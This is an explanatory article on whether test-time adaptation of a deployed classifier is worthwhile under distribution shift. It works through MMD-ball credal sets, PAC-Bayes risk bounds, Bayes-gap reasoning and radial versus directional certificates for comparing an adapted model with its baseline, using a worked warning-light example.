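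Ariq interprets the ball as a *credal set*, a concept from the theory of imprecise probability developed by the statistician Peter Walley. In this theory, a person who is unsure of an event's probability gives a lower and an upper one, such as 0.1 and 0.3 for the light being on. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) defines a credal set as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. The MMD ball qualifies because the embedding of a mixture is the same mixture of the embeddings, and any point between two points of a ball is also in the ball.

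According to *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), each member of the set captures aleatoric uncertainty, or chance, while the set as a whole represents epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance. An operator who knew that q was exactly 30% still could not say whether the light would be on in the next case, because that depends on chance. Not knowing whether q is 10% or 30% is ignorance, which more target data can reduce.

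Caprio and colleagues build such a set from several training sets, each with its own distribution, instead of using a ball. They allow for a fraction ε of contamination in each distribution, and then add all the mixtures. Suppose the light was on in 10%, 18% and 30% of cases at three earlier factories, and the operator applies this method to the inputs with 5% contamination. The lowest possible share is 0.95 × 10% = 9.5%, and the highest is 0.95 × 30% + 5% = 33.5%. This range reflects observed variation. The ball needs only one source distribution, but the operator has to choose or estimate its radius.

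Estimating the radius takes a lot of data. The concentration inequality in Ariq's first version contains an unspecified constant, so it does not give a number. A theorem in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* does. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the embedding estimated from n inputs is within

2/√n + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05 this margin is 0.044. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution, the two margins add up to 0.089. If the estimated distance is 0.141, a safe radius is then 0.230, and the possible shares run from about 4% to 36%. With only one batch of 64 target inputs, they run from 0% to 72%.

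With the set in place, the two risks in the rule are

upper risk = sup over Q in C of R(f; Q),  lower risk = inf over Q in C of R(f; Q),

where the inputs follow Q and the labels keep their usual relation to the inputs. "Sup" and "inf" are the highest and lowest values, or the limits that the values approach. These are exact properties of one fixed model and one set. They are different from the ends of a confidence interval, which come from a finite sample. With unlimited labelled source data the confidence interval for the source risk would shrink to a point, while the upper and lower risks would stay at 0.308 and 0.116.

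### From distance to risk

For photographs nobody can go through all the distributions in the ball, so Ariq bounds the change in risk using the distance. Let

L(x) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) | x]

be the model's expected loss on input x, averaged over the labels that x might have. In the example, L(0) = 0.02 and L(1) = 0.98. Under covariate shift the label probabilities for each input stay the same, so L is the same function for the source and the target. The risk is the average of L over the inputs. If L belongs to the kernel's function space, each average is an inner product, and the difference between the target risk and the source risk is

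R(f; Pₜ) − R(f; Pₛ) = ⟨L, μₜ⟩ − ⟨L, μₛ⟩ = ⟨L, μₜ − μₛ⟩.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the inner product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths. Hence

|R(f; Pₜ) − R(f; Pₛ)| ≤ ‖L‖ · ‖μₜ − μₛ‖ = ‖L‖ · MMD(Pₛ, Pₜ).

For a target share of 30%, the change in the embedding is (−0.1, 0.1). Its inner product with L = (0.02, 0.98) is −0.002 + 0.098 = 0.096, which is the true increase in risk from 0.212 to 0.308. The inequality instead multiplies the length of L, √(0.02² + 0.98²) ≈ 0.980, by the length of the change, 0.141. This gives 0.139, which overstates the increase by almost half.

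The bound would be exact only if the two vectors pointed in the same or opposite directions. Here they are about 46 degrees apart, because L contains a constant part. Subtracting 0.5 from the loss on every input lowers the source and target risks equally, so their difference stays the same. L then becomes (−0.48, 0.48), with length 0.679, and multiplying that length by 0.141 gives 0.096, the true increase. The revised preprint by Ariq and colleagues includes a similar centring step.

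The bound also depends on which inputs count as similar under the kernel, but not on the kernel's scale. Multiplying the kernel by 4 doubles every MMD and halves the norm of L, so their product stays the same. A radius such as 0.141 therefore has no meaning unless the kernel is specified. If the kernel value between "on" and "off" were 0.9 instead of 0, then for the same model and 10-point shift, the MMD would be 0.045 and the norm of L would be 2.207. Their product would be 0.099 instead of 0.139.

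### Adding the uncertainty from a finite sample

The operator does not know the exact source risk either, only the share of errors on n labelled source examples. Ariq accounts for this with a PAC-Bayes bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the bound applies to a probability distribution over models. The developer fixes a prior π over the possible models before seeing the n examples, and may then choose any posterior ρ. The risk of ρ is the average risk of a model drawn from it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π) measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. For a loss between 0 and 1, the classical theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

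R(ρ; Pₛ) ≤ R̂ₛ(ρ) + √[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))],

where R̂ₛ(ρ) is the average loss on the n examples. A matching lower bound subtracts a nearly identical term, with 2n/δ in place of n/δ. The theorem covers every posterior at once, including one that the developer chose after looking at the data.

Now let B be an upper limit on the norm of L. By the transfer step, moving from the source to any distribution in the ball changes the risk by at most Bε. The worst distribution in the ball is no exception, so

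upper risk ≤ R̂ₛ(ρ) + √[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))] + Bε.

The upper risk is the observed source error plus two allowances, one for the finite sample and the complexity of the choice, and one for the shift. Subtracting the allowances instead gives the lower risk.

Suppose the warning-light model gets 21.2% of 10,000 labelled source examples wrong, and δ is 0.05. The developer had two candidate models, "always 0" and "always 1", with equal prior probability. Choosing one with certainty gives KL = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The second term is then

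√[(0.693 + ln 200,000) / 19,998] ≈ 0.025.

The bound on the upper risk is 0.212 + 0.025 + 0.139 ≈ 0.376, and the bound on the lower risk is 0.212 − 0.026 − 0.139 ≈ 0.047. The exact upper and lower risks were 0.308 and 0.116.

The transfer step alone gives a range from 0.073 to 0.351, so more than half of the widening at each end would remain even without sampling error. A developer who fixes a single model in advance can replace PAC-Bayes with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for the average of independent observations. This reduces the sampling term to 0.012 at each end.

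The complexity term grows quickly for neural networks. If the prior is a bell curve of width σ around the source parameters θ₀, a posterior concentrated on a single set of parameters has infinite divergence, so the bound is useful only for a randomised model, which draws its parameters from a bell curve of the same width around the adapted values θ₁. Ariq and colleagues give the divergence as ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²). If an update moves 10,000 parameters by 0.01 each and σ is also 0.01, the divergence is 5,000. With n = 10,000, the second term alone is about 0.50.

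### What the bound assumes

The guarantee holds only if all of the following are true:

1. The shift is a covariate shift.
2. The expected loss L belongs to the kernel's function space, and the operator knows an upper limit B on its norm.
3. The target inputs follow a distribution inside the ball.
4. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and the kernel is bounded.
5. The n labelled examples are independent draws from the source distribution, and the developer fixed the prior without using them.
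6. If the operator estimates the radius from data, the unlabelled inputs in each sample are independent draws from one distribution, and the margin of error is part of the radius.

The rule depends mostly on the assumption of covariate shift. Suppose the light is still on in 20% of the target cases, but a worn sensor now misses many faults, so that 40% of the machines with the light off are faulty. The model's risk rises to 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.516. The input distribution has not changed, so its MMD from the source is zero, and no radius chosen from the inputs alone would account for the increase.

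When the kernel is applied to network features, the label probabilities given those features must remain stable. Stability given the full image does not guarantee this. Suppose a network computes the same features for two kinds of rash, one usually harmless and the other usually serious. If the serious kind becomes more common, the probability of a serious diagnosis given those features rises, even though the correct diagnosis for each image is unchanged.

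The second assumption usually fails for 0-1 loss when the kernel is continuous and bounded, like the Gaussian. The space of such a kernel contains only continuous functions, but a classifier's expected 0-1 loss usually jumps at its decision boundary. If inputs near the boundary have a 90% chance of being lorries, the expected loss is 0.9 on the side where the model predicts "car" and 0.1 on the other. A function with such a jump is outside the space, so it has no finite norm to bound. This problem does not arise in the warning-light example because there are only two inputs, and a kernel that treats them as distinct can represent any function on them.

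Replacing the 0-1 loss with a smoother one helps only partly. In his first version, Ariq discusses cross-entropy, the log loss common in training. Gaussian kernels can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, but he acknowledges that this does not limit the norm, because closer approximations may need ever larger norms. The revised preprint also gives a counterexample in which the loss is smooth for each label but the correct label switches from 0 to 1 at one input value. The expected loss drops by 1/4 at that point, so it again falls outside the space.

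Ariq suggests estimating the norm by kernel ridge regression. The developer computes the loss on each labelled source example, fits a function from the kernel's space to these values with a penalty on its norm, and uses the norm of the fitted function as the estimate. But the penalty lowers that norm, so the estimate depends on the penalty strength the developer chooses. Ariq and colleagues later point out that on a continuous range of inputs, the fit guarantees nothing about the loss between the sampled inputs. The method therefore gives an estimate of B, but the theorem requires an upper limit.

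### How bounds change the verdicts

In practice the operator would have to apply the rule using the bounds, because the exact upper and lower risks are unknown. For the warning light, this changes two of the three verdicts:

| Tolerance | Exact risks: 0.116 to 0.308 | Bounds: 0.047 to 0.376 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Leave the model alone | Adapt |
| 0.25 | Adapt | Adapt |
| 0.10 | Adaptation is futile | Adapt |

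At a tolerance of 0.35, the model is acceptable throughout the ball, but the upper bound of 0.376 is too loose to show this. The model is unacceptable throughout the ball at a tolerance of 0.10, but because the lower bound is only 0.047, we can't use it to rule out that the model is acceptable somewhere in the ball.

If the bounds hold, the only error they can cause is a verdict of "adapt" where the exact rule gives "leave alone" or "futile". The true range lies inside the range they give, so a "leave alone" or "futile" verdict based on them agrees with the exact rule. "Adapt" covers everything in between, so it can mean either that the model's risk crosses the tolerance within the ball or that the bounds are too wide to tell. The rule gives "adapt" at any tolerance from 0.116 up to 0.308 with exact values, and from 0.047 up to 0.376 with the bounds.

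Less information therefore leads to more adaptation. With only 100 labelled source examples and the same observed error rate, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is about 0.56, so the rule would recommend adapting at every tolerance below 0.56 and could never class adaptation as futile. For an operator who knows only that the risk is between 0 and 1, the rule would recommend adapting at every tolerance below 1.

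More labelled source data alone would not fix the two changed verdicts. Even with unlimited data, the uncentred transfer step gives a range of 0.073 to 0.351, which includes both 0.10 and 0.35. Centring the loss narrows the range at n = 10,000 to 0.090–0.333. This restores "leave alone" at a tolerance of 0.35, but the verdict at 0.10 is still "adapt". With centring and about 30,000 labelled examples, the lower bound rises just above 0.10 and all three verdicts match the exact ones. This match is possible because the problem has two inputs and a loss function whose norm is known exactly.

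## Whether the rule can tell a fixable shift from an unfixable one

The warning-light model always predicts "no fault", so we can check by hand whether the verdicts "adapt" and "adaptation is futile" are right. Its risk is 0.02 + 0.96q, where q is the share of cases with the light on. This risk is 0.212 on the source data and ranges from 0.116 to 0.308 over the ball.

### Large shifts never count as futile

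Because the ball is centred on the source distribution, the lower risk cannot exceed the source risk, whatever the model, kernel or radius. A "futile" verdict requires a lower risk above the tolerance, so the source risk must be above it too. The verdict can therefore apply only to a model that was already unacceptable on the source distribution, which labelled source data would have shown before deployment.

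Suppose the tolerance is 0.25, which the model meets on the source distribution, and that the light then starts coming on in 90% of cases, and the risk rises to 0.884. A ball that just reaches this target has a radius of 0.990 and contains every share from 0% to 90%. The lower risk is therefore 0.02, and the rule returns "adapt". A wider ball can only reduce the lower risk or leave it unchanged, so a "futile" verdict becomes harder to get as the operator allows for a larger shift.

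A small radius can instead make the rule leave a model alone when its risk is above the tolerance. Ariq's first version suggests setting the radius from the null distribution of an MMD test, which is the spread of distances between samples from the same distribution. For the warning light, with 10,000 inputs per sample, about 95% of these distances are below 0.016. A ball of that radius contains only shares between 18.9% and 21.1%, and the upper risk over it is 0.223. At a tolerance of 0.25, the rule would leave the model alone even if the true share had risen to 30% and the risk to 0.308. The MMD test would easily detect this shift, but the upper risk would not apply to the target because the target would be outside the ball.

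### The lower risk belongs to one model

At a tolerance of 0.10, the lower risk of 0.116 produces the verdict "futile". But a model that predicts X reports a fault whenever the light is on, so it is wrong only when the light is wrong, and its risk is 0.02 on every distribution in the ball. In their revised preprint, Ariq and colleagues use this replacement as an example of an update worth accepting.

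The verdict would be correct if all the current model's errors were due to chance. Ariq's first version labels the source risk "aleatoric" (due to chance), which may explain why the verdict seemed reasonable. For the warning light, chance accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.212 source risk, and the other 0.192 arises because the model does not use the light.

If all of a model's errors were due to chance, it would already make the best prediction for every input. Under covariate shift, no update could improve it on any distribution, so every "adapt" verdict would be wrong. The rule's two verdicts about adaptation therefore depend on opposite assumptions, since "futile" is safe if the model has no room for improvement and "adapt" makes sense only if it has some.

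One possible defence of the rule is that test-time adaptation usually changes the current model only a little, so the current model's risk is a guide to what an update can achieve. Under 0-1 loss, if an update changes the predicted class for at most a share d of the inputs on every distribution in the set, the risk falls by at most d, because each changed prediction removes at most one error. If the lower risk is above the tolerance plus d, no such update can make the model acceptable anywhere in the set.

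This corrected version of the "futile" verdict is valid, but d can be large. In the ageing-camera example, recomputing the normalisation statistics raised accuracy on noisy images by 34.5 percentage points, so it must have changed at least 34.5% of the predictions. With d = 0.345 and a tolerance of 0.10, the lower risk would have to exceed 0.445 before the operator could rule out adaptation.

### The rule ignores the update

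At a tolerance of 0.25, the rule triggers adaptation because the upper risk, 0.308, exceeds the tolerance. Suppose the light is still on in 20% of cases and the update makes the model always predict a fault. Since 78.8% of the machines have no fault, the risk rises from 0.212 to 0.788. Always predicting a fault is worse than never predicting one whenever the light is on less than half the time, which is true of every distribution in the ball.

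If the proposed update were "predict X" instead, it would reduce the risk to 0.02. The rule gives the same verdict for both updates because its calculation uses neither update's risk. Ariq and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the revised preprint, writing that an upper risk below the tolerance supports deployment within the credal set but "does not compare actual risks of two predictors".

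*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that acting on a credal set requires a decision rule, and that researchers have proposed several. A cautious rule is to choose the option with the lowest upper risk. For the warning light, the upper risk is 0.308 for keeping the model, 0.884 for "always 1" and 0.02 for "predict X". The operator would switch to "predict X" if it were available, and otherwise keep the current model. This rule needs the upper risk of every option, while the tolerance rule uses only one.

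*Drift to Action Controllers* (2026) introduces Drift2Act, a system that responds to high risk in the opposite way. It obtains a few labels for recent inputs and uses them to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's current risk. While the bound is within the tolerance, Drift2Act allows lightweight actions such as recalibration and test-time adaptation. Once the bound exceeds the tolerance, Drift2Act abstains or hands cases over, then restores an earlier model or retrains.

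This bound differs from Ariq's upper risk because it concerns one stream of data and relies on labels. Both are warnings that the model may be unacceptable, but only Ariq's rule responds with an unlabelled update. One argument for Drift2Act's order is that such an update can do damage, which a model comfortably within its tolerance can better absorb. *Drift to Action Controllers* reports almost no safety violations in tests on two image datasets and a synthetic stream. But it tested the controller as a whole, including its labels and its option to retrain, so the result is weak evidence about when adaptation is wise.

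### What adaptation can gain under covariate shift

The Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the most likely label for every input, stays optimal under covariate shift. Its risk is the Bayes risk, the lowest any predictor could reach. Adaptation can lower the risk only if the current model's predictions differ from this classifier's.

With two classes and 0-1 loss, the possible gain on a distribution Q is

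R(f; Q) − R\*(Q) = E[ |2p₁(x) − 1| · 1{f(x) ≠ f\*(x)} ],

where R\* is the Bayes risk, f\* the Bayes-optimal classifier, and p₁(x) the probability that the label of x is 1. The last factor is 1 where the two classifiers disagree and 0 elsewhere. The warning-light model disagrees with f\* only when the light is on, where |2 × 0.98 − 1| = 0.96. The possible gain is thus 0.96q, or 0.192 on the source distribution, and the remaining 0.02 is the Bayes risk.

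*A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) proves a similar result for squared loss when the system receives labelled examples at test time. The risk splits into a part that no predictor can remove and a "Bayes gap", and an update can reduce the risk only by reducing this gap.

A large gap does not guarantee that adapting the model will help. Suppose the model predicts 10 and the best available prediction is 14, so the squared gap is 16. An update that changes the prediction to 13 reduces the squared gap to 1, but one that changes it to 19 increases it to 25. An update in the right direction helps only if it moves the prediction by less than twice the required amount.

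A model's form can be too restrictive to match the Bayes-optimal classifier, which statisticians call misspecification. Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that if a family of models includes the true relation between inputs and labels, ordinary fitting to a large source sample is best even under covariate shift. Otherwise, giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target can improve the fit.

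In an example of misspecification from Ariq and colleagues, the only available models are "always 0" and "always 1". "Always 0" is better when the light is on in 20% of cases, and "always 1" is better when it is on in 80%. In both situations the better model has a risk of 0.212 and the other has 0.788. The meaning of the light has not changed, but the better model changes because each model gives the same answer in every case, and a different answer is now more often correct.

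Large neural networks are much less restrictive, but they can fit poorly on inputs that were rare in training, such as very noisy photographs. Upper and lower risk do not measure how much of the error comes from this poor fit. Two models could both have an upper risk of 0.308 even if one had a Bayes gap of 0.288 and the other had none.

### Centring the set on the target inputs

The operator can observe the target inputs, so an obvious repair is to centre the ball on them and make the radius cover only the sampling error. With 10,000 target inputs, the kernel-embedding theorem gives a margin of 0.044, or 3.1 percentage points in the share. If the light is on in 90% of these inputs, the ball contains shares from 86.9% to 93.1%. The current model's lower risk is then 0.854 and its upper risk is 0.914. At a tolerance of 0.25 the rule returns "futile", so a model that was acceptable on the source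 distribution can now receive this verdict.

But this verdict is wrong. On the same ball, the risk of "always 1" lies between 0.086 and 0.146, well within the tolerance. The original ball, centred on the source, led to "adapt", which would have been the better advice. Recentring the ball removes one objection, but the rule still uses the current model's risk to estimate what an update can achieve, and recentring makes that problem more serious.

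More data make this worse. As the sample grows, the target-centred ball shrinks towards a single distribution, where the upper and lower risks both equal the model's actual risk. If that risk is within the tolerance, the verdict is to leave the model alone, and if it is above, the verdict is that adaptation is futile. An operator who followed the rule and knew the target distribution and the model's risk on it perfectly would therefore never adapt.

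Another obstacle in practice is that the operator has labels only for the source data. The bound on the lower risk therefore still starts from the source risk and subtracts a multiple of the distance, so it cannot exceed the source risk wherever the ball is centred. To show that risk has risen, the operator has to use the direction of the shift, which in this example is towards the input that the model usually gets wrong. The revised preprint keeps that direction but applies it to the difference between two models' risks.

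### What the rule still gets right

The verdict "leave the model alone" is correct despite all these objections, provided the bound's assumptions hold. An update might still improve the model, as "predict X" would, but the operator asked only for an acceptable model.

The best defence of the "adapt" verdict is that Ariq claims in the first version only that adaptation "may" reduce risk. On this reading, an operator who gets the verdict should examine the available updates and use a separate test to decide whether to apply one. This is a reasonable first screen for a large number of deployed models. But the "may" gives little information about any particular model, because adaptation may also reduce the risk of a model within its tolerance.

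"Futile" is also a useful warning. A model whose lower risk exceeds the tolerance is unacceptable on every distribution in the set, so the operator should not keep using it unchanged. That is a reason to replace or withdraw the model, but it does not show that adaptation would fail.

### Three reasons why adaptation may be unable to help

"Adaptation cannot reduce risk" can refer to three different situations, each with its own remedy.

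In one situation, the Bayes risk itself is above the tolerance. A simple model analysed in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* can illustrate this. The input is a single measurement, and two equally common classes have normal distributions centred on −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier's threshold is 0. It errs when a measurement falls more than two standard deviations from its own class mean towards the other class's mean, which happens 2.3% of the time.

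Suppose the instrument wears out and the standard deviation doubles to 2. The threshold is now one standard deviation from each mean, and the error rate rises to 15.9%. By symmetry, 0 is still the best threshold, so no classifier based on this measurement can meet a 10% tolerance, even if it is retrained on unlimited labelled data. The operator needs a better instrument, a second measurement or people to handle the ambiguous cases.

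Now suppose the instrument instead adds 2 to every measurement, so the class means are 0 and 4. The frozen classifier gets about half the lower class wrong, and its error rate is 25.0%. The paper's adaptation method, recentring, moves the threshold to the average of an unlabelled batch. Its formulas give the following error rates for batches of 64:

| Change in the measurements | Frozen model | After recentring | Bayes risk |
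|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Every measurement rises by 2 | 25.0% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| The standard deviation doubles | 15.9% | 16.2% | 15.9% |

The fixable shift does more damage to the frozen model than the unfixable one, so the size of the damage is no guide to whether an update will help. The tolerance rule cannot separate the two cases either. The source risk is 2.3% in both, so with any set that contains the source, the lower risk is at most 2.3% and the rule can never say "futile" at a tolerance of 10%. (Neither change is a covariate shift, so the bounds would not be guaranteed anyway.)

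Recentring also introduces error, because a batch gives only a noisy estimate of the mean. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* proves that every batch size has one critical shift, below which keeping the model is better and above which recentring is better. For large batches of n measurements, the critical shift is approximately √(μ² + σ²)/√n, where the class means are ±μ and the standard deviation is σ. In the original example, this is about 0.28 for a batch of 64, and a batch four times as large would halve it.

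In other cases, a good enough classifier exists, but the update cannot reach it. Suppose an update can only choose between "always 0" and "always 1", and the light is on half the time. Both models have a risk of 0.50, although "predict X" would have a risk of 0.02. Wakayama shows that the same can happen when updates can change only a fixed part of a network's parameters, because part of the mismatch can remain however many steps the system takes. Tent, which changes less than 1% of the parameters, may have a similar limit.

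The remedy is to let the update change more of the model, or to retrain it. Schirmer and colleagues favour retraining when adaptation falls short, but retraining would not help if the Bayes risk were the obstacle.

A good update may also exist and be reachable, but the operator cannot identify it from the data. The two hypothetical worlds with identical inputs are an example. With a tolerance of 30%, the adapted model is acceptable in the first (25% error) and the original model in the second (21%), but an operator who sees only the inputs cannot tell which world is real. More unlabelled inputs would not help, but a few dozen labels probably would, since the current model's error rate differs by 35 percentage points between the worlds.

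### The rule restated with best attainable risk

A rule about what adaptation can achieve has to refer to the models that an update could produce. Let F be the set of these models, including the current model f. The best attainable risk on a distribution Q is

R_F(Q) = min over g in F of R(g; Q).

It always lies between the Bayes risk and the risk of the current model:

R\*(Q) ≤ R_F(Q) ≤ R(f; Q).

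The original rule uses the quantity on the right, and a rule based on the Bayes risk would use the one on the left. The middle one leads to these verdicts:

- If the upper risk of f is within the tolerance, leave the model alone.
- Otherwise, if some model g in F has an upper risk within the tolerance, switch to g.
- If the best attainable risk is above the tolerance on every distribution in the set, adaptation is futile.
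- In all remaining cases, collect labels, narrow the set or withdraw the model.

Here "futile" means that no update can make the model acceptable. An update might still reduce the risk from 0.50 to 0.30 when the tolerance is 0.10. For the warning light with shares between 10% and 30%, the verdicts depend on F:

| Rule and reachable models | Tolerance 0.35 | Tolerance 0.25 | Tolerance 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
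| Original rule, any F | Leave alone | Adapt | Futile |
| Restated rule, constant predictions only | Leave alone | Collect labels, narrow the set or withdraw | Futile |
| Restated rule, "predict X" also available | Leave alone | Switch to "predict X" | Switch to "predict X" |

At a tolerance of 0.10, the original rule gives the correct result if the update can produce only constant predictions, but the wrong result if it can produce "predict X". At 0.25, the rule leads to adaptation even if the only alternative to the current model is "always 1", which is worse on every distribution in the ball.

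The second condition requires a single model that is acceptable on every distribution, rather than a separate acceptable model for each. In the two hypothetical worlds, the best attainable risks are 25% and 21%, so an operator who knew which world was real could keep the risk to at most 25%. If the operator has to make the same choice in both worlds, the worst-case risk is 56.25% for keeping the model and 52.75% for adapting it. The difference between 25% and 52.75% is due to not knowing which world is real.

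The restated rule is hard to apply because the best attainable risk is hard to compute. That risk depends on the label probabilities for target inputs. Under covariate shift, the operator can learn these probabilities from labelled source data, but only for inputs that resemble those in the source data. Heavily corrupted photographs may resemble few or none of them.

The search over F is also difficult. Training finds one model, and its risk is only an upper bound on the best attainable risk. To justify a "futile" verdict, the operator has to show that every model in F has a risk above the tolerance. A lower bound on the Bayes risk would be sufficient if it were above the tolerance, but to find one the operator would have to know how often the same input can have different labels. Datasets of photographs rarely show this, since each image usually appears once with a single label.

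Wakayama derives an exact condition for when an update reduces the Bayes gap, assuming that the required corrections follow a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of random functions, and that labelled examples are available at test time. Wakayama does not claim that real errors follow this model. In practice, an operator can seldom prove that adaptation is futile. Testing one proposed update against the current model is easier, because it does not require searching over everything the update might have produced.

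## Certifying that the adapted model beats the unadapted one

In October 2026 Ariq and three co-authors revised the preprint around this easier task. The new version compares one proposed update, the candidate g, with one fixed baseline f, such as the unadapted model. It asks whether the excess risk

Δ(P) = R(g; P) − R(f; P)

is negative on the target distribution. Ariq and colleagues compute an upper bound U on the target excess risk that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the operator then applies an accept-or-retain rule:

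- If U ≤ −m, where m ≥ 0 is a margin the operator chooses, deploy the update.
- Otherwise, keep the baseline.

With a margin of 0.01, for example, a bound of −0.03 leads to deployment and a bound of −0.005 does not. If the rule deploys an update whose true excess risk is above −m, the bound must be below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. Keeping the baseline carries no such guarantee, because the update may be harmful or there may be too little data to show that it helps.

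The rule does not say whether either model is good enough to use. An operator still needs a tolerance for that.

### Why the comparison has to be paired

There are two ways to compute a worst case for the excess risk over a credal set. One is to subtract the two models' risks on each distribution and take the highest difference. The other is to subtract the baseline's lower risk from the candidate's upper risk. In an example from Ariq and colleagues, the paired calculation gives −0.1 and the separate one gives +0.5. Two possible targets with these risks are enough to produce both numbers:

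| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's risk | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Candidate's risk | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Excess risk | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The candidate is better on both targets, but under the separate calculation it could be worse by as much as 0.5. That calculation subtracts the baseline's lower risk, 0.2 on target A, from the candidate's upper risk, 0.7 on target B, although both models will face the same target. Even an operator who knew both models' exact upper and lower risks could not tell from them which model was better.

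The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a system uses a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, to collect as much reward as possible. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) study when a company can safely replace its current policy, given only an inaccurate model of how the environment responds to actions. The standard test accepts a new policy if its worst-case reward is at least as high as the current policy's best-case reward. They point out that if the uncertainty is large, even the current policy may fail this test against itself. The baseline in the table would also fail against itself, since 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, although a model's excess risk over itself is zero.

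Petrik and colleagues instead look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the current one. Keeping the current policy always gives an improvement of zero, so the policy they choose can never be worse than the current one.

### The radial certificate

Let D(x) be the candidate's expected loss on input x minus the baseline's. With 0-1 loss, D is zero wherever the two models predict the same class. Under covariate shift, D is the same function on the source and the target, so the earlier argument about one model's risk also works for the difference between two:

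Δ(Pₜ) = Δ(Pₛ) + ⟨D, μₜ − μₛ⟩ ≤ Δ(Pₛ) + ‖D‖ · ε,

where ε is an upper limit on the MMD between source and target. Adding a PAC-Bayes allowance for the error in estimating Δ(Pₛ) from labelled source data gives the *radial certificate*. It uses the size of the shift and ignores its direction.

Suppose the baseline is "always 0", the candidate is "predict X", and the warning light is on in 10% to 30% of target cases. The two models agree when the light is off. When it is on, the candidate's expected loss is 0.02 and the baseline's is 0.98, so D = (0, −0.96). On the source, where the light is on in 20% of cases, the candidate's excess risk is −0.192. The penalty for the shift is 0.96 × 0.141 ≈ 0.136, so the upper bound on the target excess risk is −0.056 before allowing for sampling error, and a rule with no margin would accept the update. The exact worst-case excess risk is −0.096, which occurs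 when the light is on in 10% of cases.

The penalty is never negative, so the bound is at least the source excess risk. If an update is worse than the baseline on the source, its source excess risk is positive, and so is the bound. This is unavoidable because the certificate covers every distribution in the ball, including the source. With finite samples, such an update can pass only if the estimate of its source excess risk is too low by more than the allowance, which the confidence level makes unlikely.

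The radial certificate is therefore of limited use for test-time adaptation. It accepts only updates that also beat the baseline on the source, which labelled source data could have revealed before deployment. Useful adaptation often lowers accuracy on some inputs while raising it on others. In the ageing-camera example, re-estimating the normalisation statistics slightly lowered accuracy on brightness-altered images and greatly raised it on noisy ones. If the source consisted of the brightness-altered images, the radial certificate would reject this update no matter how many noisy images the target contained.

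### Keeping the direction of the shift

The *directional certificate* estimates the inner product ⟨D, μₜ − μₛ⟩ instead of replacing it with its largest possible value. Suppose the share of cases with the light on rises from 20% to 80% and the candidate is "always 1". Now D = (0.96, −0.96), and the source excess risk is 0.8 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.576. The embedding changes by (−0.6, 0.6), so the inner product is −0.576 − 0.576 = −1.152. The target excess risk is therefore

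0.576 − 1.152 = −0.576.

The radial certificate adds 1.152 where it should subtract it. The resulting 1.728 is useless as a bound because excess risk cannot exceed 1.

In practice the operator has to estimate D from labelled source data and the shift from unlabelled inputs, and each estimate needs an allowance for error. Ariq and colleagues derive versions for problems with a finite number of possible inputs, where the operator can do this separately for each one. A simplified calculation with Hoeffding's inequality shows how this works. Take 10,000 labelled source cases and 10,000 unlabelled target inputs, assume that the observed frequencies match the true ones, and divide a 5% chance of failure equally among three estimates:

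- With the light on, there are 2,000 labelled cases, and D is at most −0.896.
- With the light off, there are 8,000 labelled cases, and D is at most 0.992.
- The target share is at least 78.6%.

The bound is 0.786 × (−0.896) + 0.214 × 0.992 ≈ −0.49, so the operator can be confident of an improvement of at least 49 percentage points. The true improvement is 57.6 points.

This depends on having source labels for the inputs that become common in the target. If the light had been on in only 0.1% of source cases, the operator would have ten labels for that state. Even if all ten machines had a fault, the limit on D with the light on would be about −0.095, and the bound on the target excess risk would be +0.14. The operator would then reject an update that removes most of the model's errors.

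The preprint also includes a version that allows some conditional shift. The operator supplies a limit on how far the label probabilities may have moved, and the penalty counts only inputs on which the two models disagree. In the 80% example, if nothing changes when the light is off, "always 1" remains better than "always 0" as long as more than 62% of the machines with the light on have a fault. Checking these conditions requires labels or outside knowledge, because a change in the labels alone does not affect the inputs.

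### Claims that the revision narrows or drops

The bound on a single model's risk no longer decides whether to adapt, and the verdict "futile" has no counterpart in the accept-or-retain rule.

The revision also makes weaker claims about neural networks. Ariq's first version suggested that a deployed system could monitor the MMD in real time and abstain when it became too large. The revised abstract says that the experiment on image features is not "a practical neural certificate".

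The first version also claimed that controlling the MMD during adaptation protects rare classes better than entropy minimisation does. The revised abstract omits this claim, which had weak support. The theorem behind it compares two input distributions under one fixed set of features, so it does not cover updates that change the features. The MMD is also a poor measure of shifts in rare classes. If a class makes up 1% of the inputs and a shift changes only that class, the MMD under a Gaussian kernel is at most 0.01 × √2 ≈ 0.014, even if every input in the class becomes unrecognisable. In the warning-light example, two samples of 10,000 inputs from the *same* distribution can differ by that much.

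The first version also proposed a link to conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels containing the correct one with probability at least 1 − α. It suggested raising α as the credal set widens to enlarge the prediction sets, but raising α lowers the required coverage, which allows the sets to shrink. The revised abstract omits this too.

### Results on small problems, forests and photographs

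In experiments added in the revision, Ariq and colleagues tested the switch from "always 0" to "always 1" described above, which has an excess risk of −0.576. The directional certificate accepted this update in all 1,000 runs, and the radial certificate accepted it in none.

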